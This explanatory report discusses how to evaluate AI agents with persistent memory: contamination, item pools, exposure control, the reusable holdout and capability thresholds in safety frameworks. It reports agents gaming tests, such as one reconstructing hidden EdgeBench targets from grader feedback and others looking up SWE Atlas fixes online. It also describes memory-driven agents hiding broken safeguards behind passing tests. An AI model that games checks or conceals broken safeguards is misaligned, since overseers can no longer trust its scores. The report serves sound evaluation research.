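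OpenAI recommends Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* instead, which has a public, a held-out and a private set of tasks. The public and held-out sets use code under licences that require anyone who distributes modified versions to share the source, which Scale Labs expects to discourage companies from training on it. The private set uses unpublished code that belongs to start-ups, so it is the only set whose code outsiders cannot get.

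At the bookkeeping company, form B is most likely to leak through the agent itself. The agent may have permission to search the shared drive where an employee has saved the form, or the inbox where two managers discuss it. The company should keep the form, the answers and the grading program on a system the agent can't reach, and check what the agent can find during the test. Scale Labs had to change part of SWE Atlas after models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 began looking up the original fixes online and in the code's history.

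Reference agents help equate the forms but make them harder to keep secret. Each agent has to see the whole form, so if their models come from five providers, all five receive the items. The company can reduce the risk by choosing providers that agree not to keep or train on the data, or by running models with downloadable weights on its own computers. It should delete the reference agents' logs or store them with the form.

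### When to use the form and what to release

The company should write both forms before the January test. If form B is written later, its writers may know which tasks the agent failed and unintentionally include more or fewer tasks of that kind. The company can run the reference agents on both forms just before the June test, then give form B to the working agent once. After that, form B is no longer new to this agent, unless the company made the agent's memory read-only during the test or restored it to its earlier state afterwards.

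During the test, the agent should get no grades, correct answers or error messages from the grader, since these could confirm or correct the answers it saves. It may still get feedback that the work itself would provide, such as a warning from accounting software that a ledger doesn't balance.

People can also carry test content into the agent's memory. If a manager reads that the agent failed three tasks with duplicate invoices and adds an instruction about duplicates to its files, the next score will reflect that instruction. The people who maintain the agent should receive only the total score while the form is in use, and the full results after the company retires it. This delays useful repairs, but if the test reveals a serious fault, such as payments to the wrong account, the company should fix it at once and stop using the affected items to measure growth.

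Kolen describes a way to release most items without losing the link to later forms. Some American states require testing companies to disclose every item that counts towards a person's score. A company can still equate forms by adding a separate set of common items that don't count and keeping those secret. The bookkeeping company could show its engineers all 100 scored tasks after June and hold back 20 unscored tasks for the reference agents.

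## Rotating item pools and limits on reuse

Two forms are enough for two tests. If the bookkeeping company wants to test its agent every month, it can write a large pool of tasks once, draw each month's test from it, and replace tasks that have been used too often. The agent can still remember tasks from the pool, but the company controls how many of them reappear in later tests.

### How fast a pool wears out

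Suppose the pool holds 1,000 tasks. In each wave, the company:

1. draws 100 tasks at random;
2. gives them to the agent;
3. logs which agent saw which tasks and what feedback it received;
4. retires tasks that have leaked, turned out to be faulty or come up too often;
5. adds new tasks written to the same specification.

If each wave draws a share p of the pool, a task has a chance of 1 − p of staying out of one draw and (1 − p)^k of staying out of k draws. After k waves, the expected share of the next test that the agent has already seen is therefore:

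1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this to p = 0.1. It assumes that the company leaves the pool unchanged and that having seen a task adds 20 percentage points to the agent's chance of passing it.

| Test | Tasks already seen | Inflation of the score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| January | 0% | 0 |
| February | 10% | 2.0 |
| March | 19% | 3.8 |
| April | 27% | 5.4 |
| May | 34% | 6.9 |
| June | 41% | 8.2 |

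The scores of an agent that had learned nothing on the job would rise by about 8 points, along a smooth curve that looks like real growth. The 20-point gain from repeating an item is a made-up figure. In the experiments by Dong and colleagues, repeating an item immediately often added less than 5 points, which would inflate the June score by only 2. An agent that sees correct answers could gain much more than 20.

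Never reusing tasks avoids the problem but exhausts the pool after ten waves, in October. As a compromise, after each wave the company can replace 50 of the tasks the agent has seen, which cuts the share of familiar tasks in June by half, to 20%.

The log lets the company score the unseen tasks separately. In June there would be about 59 of them. Their score would contain no item-specific carry-over, but it would be less precise, with a standard error of up to 6.5 points instead of 5. Because the draws are random, the seen and unseen tasks should be about equally hard, so the difference in their pass rates estimates how much the agent gains from having seen a task. One run gives only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 10 points.

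If the company has several agents with separate memories, it should keep a log for each, because a task that one agent has seen is still new to the others unless they share notes.

### Exposure control in adaptive tests

Testing organisations use exposure control to limit leaks among test takers, and adaptive tests make this harder. At each step, the computer prefers the item that provides the most information about the person's ability, which in a common model is:

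I = a² × P × (1 − P)

P is the person's chance of solving the item, and a measures how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test takers. Without limits, the computer would give a few very informative items to a large share of test takers. *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm* (1993), a report from the testing organisation ETS, explains why this required new safeguards. Paper tests could rely on rules about reusing forms and retaking tests, but adaptive tests use large, expensive pools and may run continually. Sommer and Arendasy report that leaked items become easier and distinguish less well between test takers.

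The Sympson-Hetter method, published in 1985, limits how often each item is used by giving it a probability of being used when the computer selects it. If the computer rejects the item, it selects another. If the computer would select an item for 60% of test takers and the limit is 20%, the item's probability should be about one third. But rejecting one item increases the use of others, which may then exceed the limit, so developers simulate many tests and adjust the probabilities until the rates of use meet the limit.

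Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues (2026) report in *S2A3* that high-stakes tests commonly let an item appear in at most about 20% of sessions. They developed a variant for the Duolingo English Test with a much stricter target of 1%. In 100,000 simulated sessions, the most-used items appeared 1.1% to 1.2% of the time, so the method enforced the target only approximately.

Two tests can still have many items in common under a ceiling on exposure rates. For two tests of the same length, drawn independently, the expected overlap is p + v/p, where p is the mean exposure rate of the items and v is the variance. If all 1,000 bookkeeping tasks have an exposure rate of 10%, v is zero and the overlap is 10%. If 200 tasks have a rate of 30% and the other 800 a rate of 5%, v is 0.01 and the overlap doubles to 20%, although neither pool exceeds a ceiling of 30%. This is why *Controlling item exposure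 and test overlap in computerized adaptive testing* extends the Sympson-Hetter method to limit the variance as well as the maximum.

These methods limit how many test takers see an item, but the bookkeeping company needs to limit how often one agent sees it. An adaptive test makes repeats more likely, because it tends to choose similar items each time for an agent whose ability has barely changed. The procedure in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* picks at random from the five most informative items, but it starts every model on the item closest to the middle of the scale. This is harmless for a model without memory, but an agent with persistent memory would get the same first item in every wave unless the company excluded all the items in the agent's log.

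### Anchor items for agents without memory

Each month's draw may be harder or easier than the last. Anchor items, which appear in every wave, could link the draws, but by June the agent would have seen each of them five times.

As with two forms, the link should come from reference agents without memory. They can attempt old and new tasks side by side, which puts the difficulty of every task on one scale before the working agent sees it. A simple scale comes from the Rasch model:

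P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the agent's ability, b the task's difficulty and P the agent's chance of passing. If a reference agent with θ = 0 passes one task 50% of the time and a second task 73% of the time, the first task has difficulty 0 and the second has difficulty −1. If the working agent passes tasks of difficulty 0 in 73% of attempts, its ability is 1, and it should pass tasks of difficulty −1 in 88% of attempts. The company can therefore compare the agent's January and June abilities even if the two tests share no tasks.

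*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes an anchor set of this kind for language models. Its developers keep only tasks that at least one model in a reference panel passes between 20% and 80% of the time. They fit the Rasch model to the results and can later place new tasks on the same scale. The scale becomes unreliable for a model much stronger or weaker than the panel, because too few tasks are near its level. If the bookkeeping agent becomes much stronger than its reference agents, the company has to add stronger reference agents and harder tasks.

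A single reference agent can also give the wrong conversion between test versions. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* compared seven AI systems' results on two versions of METR's Time Horizon, which measures how long a task AI can complete. If the revision had changed every system's result by the same factor, a line fitted to the two sets of results on a logarithmic scale would have a slope of 1. The estimated slope was 1.21, with a confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39, so the right adjustment probably depends on how capable the system is. The paper recommends choosing reference agents from across the score range and from different model families.

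### How feedback uses up a pool

Feedback can give an agent the answer to a task it has seen only once. Suppose the grader reports how far each total is from the correct one. The agent answers 4,000 on task 17 and learns that this total is off by 310. The correct total must be 3,690 or 4,310, and a second attempt will show which.

*EdgeBench* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents work on long tasks and can submit many attempts. On a task about the wake behind a cylinder, one agent made more than 400 submissions and reconstructed the hidden targets by treating the reported errors as equations. The developers responded to this and other exploits by reducing or combining feedback, limiting the number of submissions and adding waiting periods. They acknowledge that these controls don't stop every such strategy.

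Withholding item-level results greatly reduces what a test reveals. A list of 100 pass-or-fail results contains up to 100 bits of information, while a total from 0 to 100 contains less than 7. According to *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), repeated selection can inflate a score by at most on the order of √(k/N), leaving out a small term, where k is the number of bits revealed and N is the number of items. If the company gave the same 100 tasks ten times, item-level results would reveal up to 1,000 bits and totals at most 67, so the limit on inflation would be almost four times as high with item-level results. Even one bit per round, such as whether a new version beat the old one, can be enough for some inflation.

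Category scores reveal more than a single total. Allouah and Duchi (2026) measured the difference in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* by attacking four language model benchmarks. They made thousands of random rules that each assigned every question to one of two models. They kept the rules that did well on the test questions by luck and let them vote on which model should answer each question.

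The resulting system often ranked first on the reused questions but never on held-out ones. This false win occurred in 49% of trials on average when the leaderboard revealed only new overall records. It occurred in 95% when the leaderboard revealed a submission's category scores if no earlier submission had matched or beaten it in every category. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

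For a company that sees one score a month, the agent's notes are a bigger concern than this kind of selection. That changes if its engineers try hundreds of versions of the agent on the same tasks.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Engineers who need frequent scores on the same hidden tasks can limit what each score reveals. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a procedure that does this for machine learning competitions. The published score changes only if a submission beats the previous best by more than a set margin, and the new score is rounded to a multiple of that margin. If the margin is 5 points and the best score is 50, a submission that scores 54 leaves the published score at 50, while one that scores 57 raises it to 55. Competitors therefore can't build on small gains that may be due to luck.

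With n test items and k submissions, the error in the published best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it grows very slowly with the number of submissions. This guarantee has several assumptions:

- The items are independent random draws from the population of tasks that matters.
- Competitors learn about the hidden answers only from the published scores.
- If each team has its own Ladder, no team uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

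The protection also weakens if users can rank submissions by many different weightings of the categories. Allouah and Duchi prove that, with enough categories, the required number of items grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so four times as many submissions require about twice as many items.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) introduces Thresholdout, a version of the reusable holdout, which uses an open set of tasks and a hidden one. If an agent's scores on the two sets are close, the engineers receive only the open score, which they could have calculated themselves. If the scores differ by more than a threshold, they receive the hidden score with random noise added. For example, an agent that scores 60 on the open tasks and 59 on the hidden ones gets a result of 60, while one that scores 70 and 58 gets a result near 58. Each hidden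 score released uses up part of a fixed budget, and the procedure returns no more scores once the budget runs out. Both sets must come from the same population of tasks.

Neither method protects against an agent that remembers the hidden tasks, because such an agent learns from the tasks as well as the scores. To prevent this, the company would have to run each version on a fork and delete the fork afterwards. The Ladder is also unsuitable for tracking one agent over time, because it reports only the best score so far and would hide a decline.

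### Benchmarks that refresh their items

Public benchmarks replace items mainly to keep them out of models' training data. A pace that works for this purpose can be too slow for an agent with persistent memory.

The LiveBench benchmark covers subjects such as mathematics, coding and data analysis. In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) planned to replace an average of one sixth of the questions each month, to refresh the whole set in about six months. They keep new questions private for a month. The actual pace has varied, and their second update replaced 132 of 1,000 questions. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of state-of-the-art results, still describes the monthly schedule.

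With one sixth of the questions replaced each month, an agent that took the full benchmark in January would already have seen 83% of the questions in February. If having seen a question raised accuracy on it by 20 percentage points, the agent's February score would be inflated by almost 17 points. The set would not be completely new to the agent until July.

Scores from different releases are also hard to compare, because White and colleagues prefer to replace the oldest and easiest tasks. Epoch AI notes that tasks and scoring rules are fixed within each release, so scores from the same release can be compared fairly. A tester could reuse an old release to keep the difficulty constant, but an agent with memory might recognise every question.

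LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems and records when each appeared, so testers can select problems newer than a model's training data. According to systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench*, the latest public release as of July 2026 had 1,055 problems, the newest from April 2025. A model trained on more recent data could have seen all of them. Releases are cumulative, and this one included all 880 problems from the previous release, so an agent tested on that release would already have seen 83% of the problems in this one. A score is hard to interpret without knowing which release and range of dates the tester used.

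SWE-rebench comes closest to drawing tasks without reuse. Its automated system turns real software issues into tasks, and *SWE-rebench* (2025) reports more than 21,000 of them. The leaderboard can show results on a single month's new tasks, and it flags results that include tasks older than the model. But the same models scored very differently in two consecutive months. The table combines results from SWE-rebench (2026) and AI-Radar (2026).

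| Model | 48 tasks from January 2026 | 57 tasks from February 2026 | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 51.0% | 64.4% | 13.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | 13.6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | 14.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | 15.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | 20.6 |

All seven models gained at least 13 points, so better models are an unlikely explanation. The February tasks may have been easier. With sets this small, chance alone can produce a standard error of almost 10 points. For February, the developers also removed an 80-step limit and a worked example, and for some tasks they added descriptions of the functions that the tests use.

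Running the same models on the January tasks under the February rules would separate the two causes. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison when a benchmark changes. An adjustment based on Claude Opus 4.6 alone would subtract 13.6 points from every February score, and GLM-5 would still appear to have gained about 7 points.

In May 2026, SWE-rebench moved from small monthly sets to larger batches. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) reports 110 new tasks for March, April and part of May. Luck affects scores less with larger batches, but testers wait longer for new tasks.

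### New items with an old trick

Even an unlimited supply of new items won't prevent reuse if one saved method solves them all. In the Game of 24, GPT-4o received only new puzzles, but its stored program worked on all of them.

Some of LiveBench's tasks could have the same weakness for an agent that can run code. One is a logic puzzle about people standing in a line, each with a different food, nationality and hobby. With three people, there are only 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible arrangements, so an agent could save a program that checks them all and reuse it in every later release. White and colleagues generate many of their tasks automatically, which makes monthly updates easier, but new questions can then follow an old pattern.

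The overlap formula doesn't account for this because it counts individual items. Suppose the company made its 1,000 bookkeeping tasks from 20 templates, with 50 tasks each. After one draw of 100 tasks, the agent has seen only 10% of the pool. But the chance that a given template is missing from that draw is about 0.5%, so the agent has probably seen at least one task from every template, including the one with duplicate invoices.

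Sommer and Arendasy distinguish between "radicals", the features that determine how hard an item is, and "incidentals", surface features such as names. They recommend recording the combination of radicals behind each item, so that testers can control the exposure of content as well as of single items. The bookkeeping company could likewise log the template behind each task and keep five templates out of every test until June. If the agent then does better on unseen tasks from the familiar templates than on tasks from the five new ones, after adjusting for difficulty, it may have learned the familiar templates from earlier tests. It could also have learned them from real accounts with the same problems. To check this, the company can give both sets of tasks to an agent with the same work history but no earlier tests.

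## What a score from a previously tested agent can show

The bookkeeping agent's June score of 62 shows how well it did on 100 tasks it had already seen, using the memory it had then. The company probably wants to know more broadly what the agent can do with no memory, what it can do on new work with its current memory, or what it could learn to do with practice. Each of these questions needs a separate test.

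### Three claims and the tests that support them

The scores in the table are invented.

| Claim | Test that supports it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do from a cold start | Unseen tasks, with memory emptied before each one | 47 |
| What it can do with its present memory | Unseen tasks, each starting from the same snapshot of today's memory | 59 |
| What it could come to do with practice | Many graded attempts on a writable fork, then unseen tasks with the memory that results | 71 |

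All three scores can be correct for the same agent in the same week. A buyer installing a new copy needs the 47, and a manager deciding whether to give the working agent another client next week needs the 59. The 71 matters to anyone planning which jobs the agent could take on in a year, or worried about what someone could train it to do.

The present-memory score can go out of date quickly. Zhu and colleagues ran agents for 50 to 200 sessions and tested them at intervals, using tests that left their memory unchanged. Accuracy fell overall, at a rate that depended on the memory system. Some systems also lost facts they had previously kept when the researchers replaced the model that maintained the memory. The company should therefore record when it measured a score of 59, and measure it again after changing the model.

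An agent's practice score depends on how much it has practiced. A score of 71 after 20 graded rounds doesn't show what the agent would score after 200.

### Contamination or capability

The company uses its 100 tasks to judge how the agent would handle thousands of others that it will never check. People who regard learning from a test as contamination argue that the 100 tasks can't serve this purpose once the agent has studied them, because it no longer handles them as it would handle the others.

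On this view, both stored answers and general lessons are a problem. Test writers prefer tasks with clean data and clear solutions because these are easy to grade, so an agent that learns from tests may improve mainly at such tasks. Comparisons also become unfair, since an agent with five earlier tests can beat an equally good one with none. Testing more often would make this worse. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) warns that a continuously tested model might learn to pass evaluations instead of to be safe. The warning concerns models whose weights change in use, and the article sets memory aside because a person can delete a harmful document. But an agent can also write notes on how to pass, and Chen and colleagues found that deleting a record doesn't help if a summary of it survives.

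People who regard the same learning as capability point out that companies want agents to improve with use. The bookkeeping agent closes the same clients' books every month, and people correct its mistakes so that a task it fails in January might be one it can complete by June. A tester who empties its memory removes an ability the company is paying for, and may rank a fast learner no higher than an agent that makes the same mistake every month. Even remembering an exact answer can be useful if, for example, a client's ledger contains the same odd entry each month.

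*Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis* (2026) similarly argues that tests of security agents should focus on whether an agent retains corrections and applies them to future cases. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues object more generally to testing a learning system as if it were frozen, because this misses how its behaviour develops.

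Much of the disagreement disappears once both sides specify the claim. For a cold start, anything the agent learned from an earlier test is contamination. For the practice claim, learning is what the test is supposed to measure. The present-memory claim is harder, because the answer depends on how closely the tested tasks resemble future ones. Let r be the share of future tasks that repeat tested ones. The expected pass rate at work is then:

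r × (pass rate on seen tasks) + (1 − r) × (pass rate on unseen tasks)

Suppose the agent passes 80% of seen tasks and 59% of unseen ones. If 5% of its future work repeats the test, it should pass about 60% of all its future work, so the 80% is almost irrelevant to its overall pass rate. If 60% repeats the test, it should pass about 72%. The feedback in future work also has to be similar to the feedback in the test. An agent that saw the correct answers in January will learn more slowly from clients who only complain when something goes wrong.

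A company that doesn't know r should report the two pass rates separately, with the rate on unseen tasks first. A reader who knows r can combine the two rates, but can't recover them from a single mixed score. Even the security paper, which favours rewarding what an agent learns, calls for the agent to improve on a similar message that was not available when it formed its lesson.

### Inability arguments

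The choice of claim matters most in an inability argument, in which a developer uses test results to argue that a system lacks a dangerous capability. Such arguments are common because most developers' safety policies depend on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists these thresholds among the elements that twelve companies' policies share. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, a model that reaches none of the thresholds counts as an acceptable risk because it should lack dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three GPT-5.6 models below the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

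A success can show that an agent has a capability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. After one failed attempt, a success rate as high as 95% can't be ruled out at the usual 5% significance level. Sixty failures in a row lower that limit to about 5%. These limits assume that the agent starts every attempt with the same memory. Developers who argue that an agent won't become dangerous in use need evidence about what it could do with practice, which failures without practice don't provide.

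Memory can greatly reduce the number of attempts an agent needs to succeed. Suppose an agent has to complete five steps in a row to break into a network, each step has a 30% chance of success, and an attempt ends at the first failed step. Without memory, each attempt has a 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, chance of success, so the agent needs about 410 attempts on average. There is an 86% chance that 60 attempts would all fail. If the agent instead saves how it completed each step and can always repeat it, each new attempt gets back to the step where the last one failed, and the agent needs only about 13 attempts on average.

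In this example, the agent may have learned nothing that works on another network. The bookkeeping company would subtract such item-specific gains if it wanted to know how well its agent would do for new clients. A real attacker, however, may attack the same target repeatedly. In that case r is close to 1, and the agent's memory of the target is part of the danger.

Memory matters less to an inability argument if the model is far below the threshold, but developers of the strongest models have less and less room for error. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not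 rule out critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. After gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model did meet the threshold. Neither case was about persistent memory, but if a model is this close to a threshold, even a moderate gain from practice could move an agent based on it past the threshold.

### Practice as a search for the upper limit

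Testers can look for that gain by letting an agent practise on purpose. Test reactivity, which distorts a measurement of ordinary growth, then becomes a tool. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Make several writable forks, some with empty memory and others with different histories of work.
2. Let them practise in an isolated environment, with at least as much time, computing power and feedback as a real attacker could obtain.
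3. Save snapshots at intervals, and test each one on unseen tasks with writing switched off.
4. Take the best snapshot from any fork, and test it again on another set of unseen tasks.

The core of this procedure comes from the "trajectory elicitation sandboxes" proposed by Pacchiardi and colleagues, where a system learns over many sessions and testers regularly pause its learning to measure it. Memory can also make an agent worse, so testers save snapshots in case the last one isn't the best. The second test in step 4 is needed because the best of 50 snapshots probably scored well partly by luck. For a threat against one particular target, testers should also measure how well the forks do when they return to that target.

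If every fork still fails, the inability argument is much stronger than after a cold-start test, but it is not a proof. Pacchiardi and colleagues explain why using attractors, the stable patterns that a dynamical system may settle into depending on where it starts. In an agent with stored memory, existing notes influence which notes it retrieves and what it writes next, so it can become stuck in one way of working. A single fork that becomes dangerous proves that this can happen, but even a hundred harmless forks could come from an agent that would become dangerous after some rare sequence of tasks. The forks should therefore start from different memories, although no finite number of them can rule out every sequence.

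Testers should delete the practised forks and keep the forks' notes away from the deployed agent. If practice succeeds, those notes may contain a working method for breaking into a network, and copying them into the deployed agent would give it the capability the test was meant to detect. It would also no longer be the agent whose risks the developer had assessed.

Notes from harmless practice can also lead to unsafe behavior later. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents asked to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up later acted on high-stakes tasks without checking. A legitimate repair to a test led agents to hide broken safeguards behind passing tests. The experiments mostly tested one model family, in scenarios designed to provoke harm, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

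If the bookkeeping company still wants its agent to keep what it learned from practising reconciliations, it should treat the agent as changed and test more than its accuracy. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that evidence of capability is not evidence of safety. The company can't tell from a rise in score from 59 to 71 whether the agent still asks before it sends a payment.

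### What safety frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to recognising the problem. It calls any one-time measurement of a model's capabilities "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because better tools and techniques keep appearing. The same reasoning applies to an agent's own notes. The table compares OpenAI's provisions with those of Google's framework and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

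| Developer | Effort to find a model's full capability | When to assess again |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Highest-capability settings, the best available supporting software and almost no refusals | For new frontier models, and when significant new features or other changes make the old report inapplicable |
| Google | Suitable supporting software, computing power and other aids | When a new version has gained enough capability to undermine the earlier case for accepting its risks |
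| Anthropic | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk | Every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models |

None of the three mentions persistent memory in its provisions on assessing capabilities or sets a number of attempts, though their general wording could cover memory. Under OpenAI's rules, launching a memory feature might count as a significant change. But when one customer's agent fills its memory over five months, OpenAI has released nothing new, and none of the listed examples clearly applies. Google also ties its reassessments to new model versions, although it learns from monitoring after release too. Anthropic's regular reports could detect effects of accumulated memory, but only if the underlying evaluations include agents with full memories.

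Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, where testers count the best of a model's several attempts. It judged the risk of substantially underestimating its models to be low. But best-of-N would not measure what cold-start tests miss, because its attempts don't share notes. In the network example, an agent tested this way would probably find nothing in 60 tries.

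Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. These reviews are also tied to the model's stages of release, not to the growth of an agent's memory. OpenAI does monitor its frontier models in most settings where people use them, so it might notice if an agent's behaviour became dangerous.

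The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for evaluation throughout a model's lifecycle. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, this means lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points and full risk assessments before release and before each update of the provider's report. But the chapter applies to providers of models, not of AI systems, and persistent memory is part of the system, so it is unclear how far a model provider would have to test the memory that a customer's agent builds up.

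*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends separate controls on how an agent writes, keeps, retrieves and deletes memories, along with tests for outdated memories and for harmful influence that persists between sessions. The Oxford Martin article proposes retesting a model automatically if its weights drift too far from the state that evaluators approved. A developer could adapt this proposal to memory, for example by requiring a new test after every 500 jobs. Developers can't realistically run a full evaluation after every note that every customer's agent writes, as Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge. Retesting after a fixed number of jobs would be a compromise, and it would be more useful if practice on forks had shown how quickly the agent changes.

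### What a report should state

Readers can work out which claim a score supports only if the report gives a few facts about the test:

- **Memory state:** whether the agent started with empty memory or a snapshot, the date of the snapshot, and whether the agent could write during the test.
- **Earlier exposure:** how many times this agent, or any agent whose memory it inherited or shared, had taken the test or a related form.
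- **Feedback:** whether the agent received grades, error messages or correct answers, in this test and in earlier ones.
- **Item overlap:** how many items the agent had seen before, how many came from a familiar template, and the separate scores on seen and unseen items.
- **Number of runs:** how many times the testers ran each item, how many separately built memories they tested, and how much the scores varied.
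- **Memory afterwards:** whether the testers deleted the fork, restored the earlier state or left the new notes in the working agent.

For the bookkeeping agent, the company might write: "In one run in June, the agent completed 62 of 100 tasks. It had attempted all of them in January, when it received no grades. It started with its working memory, could write to it throughout, and has kept its notes from both tests."
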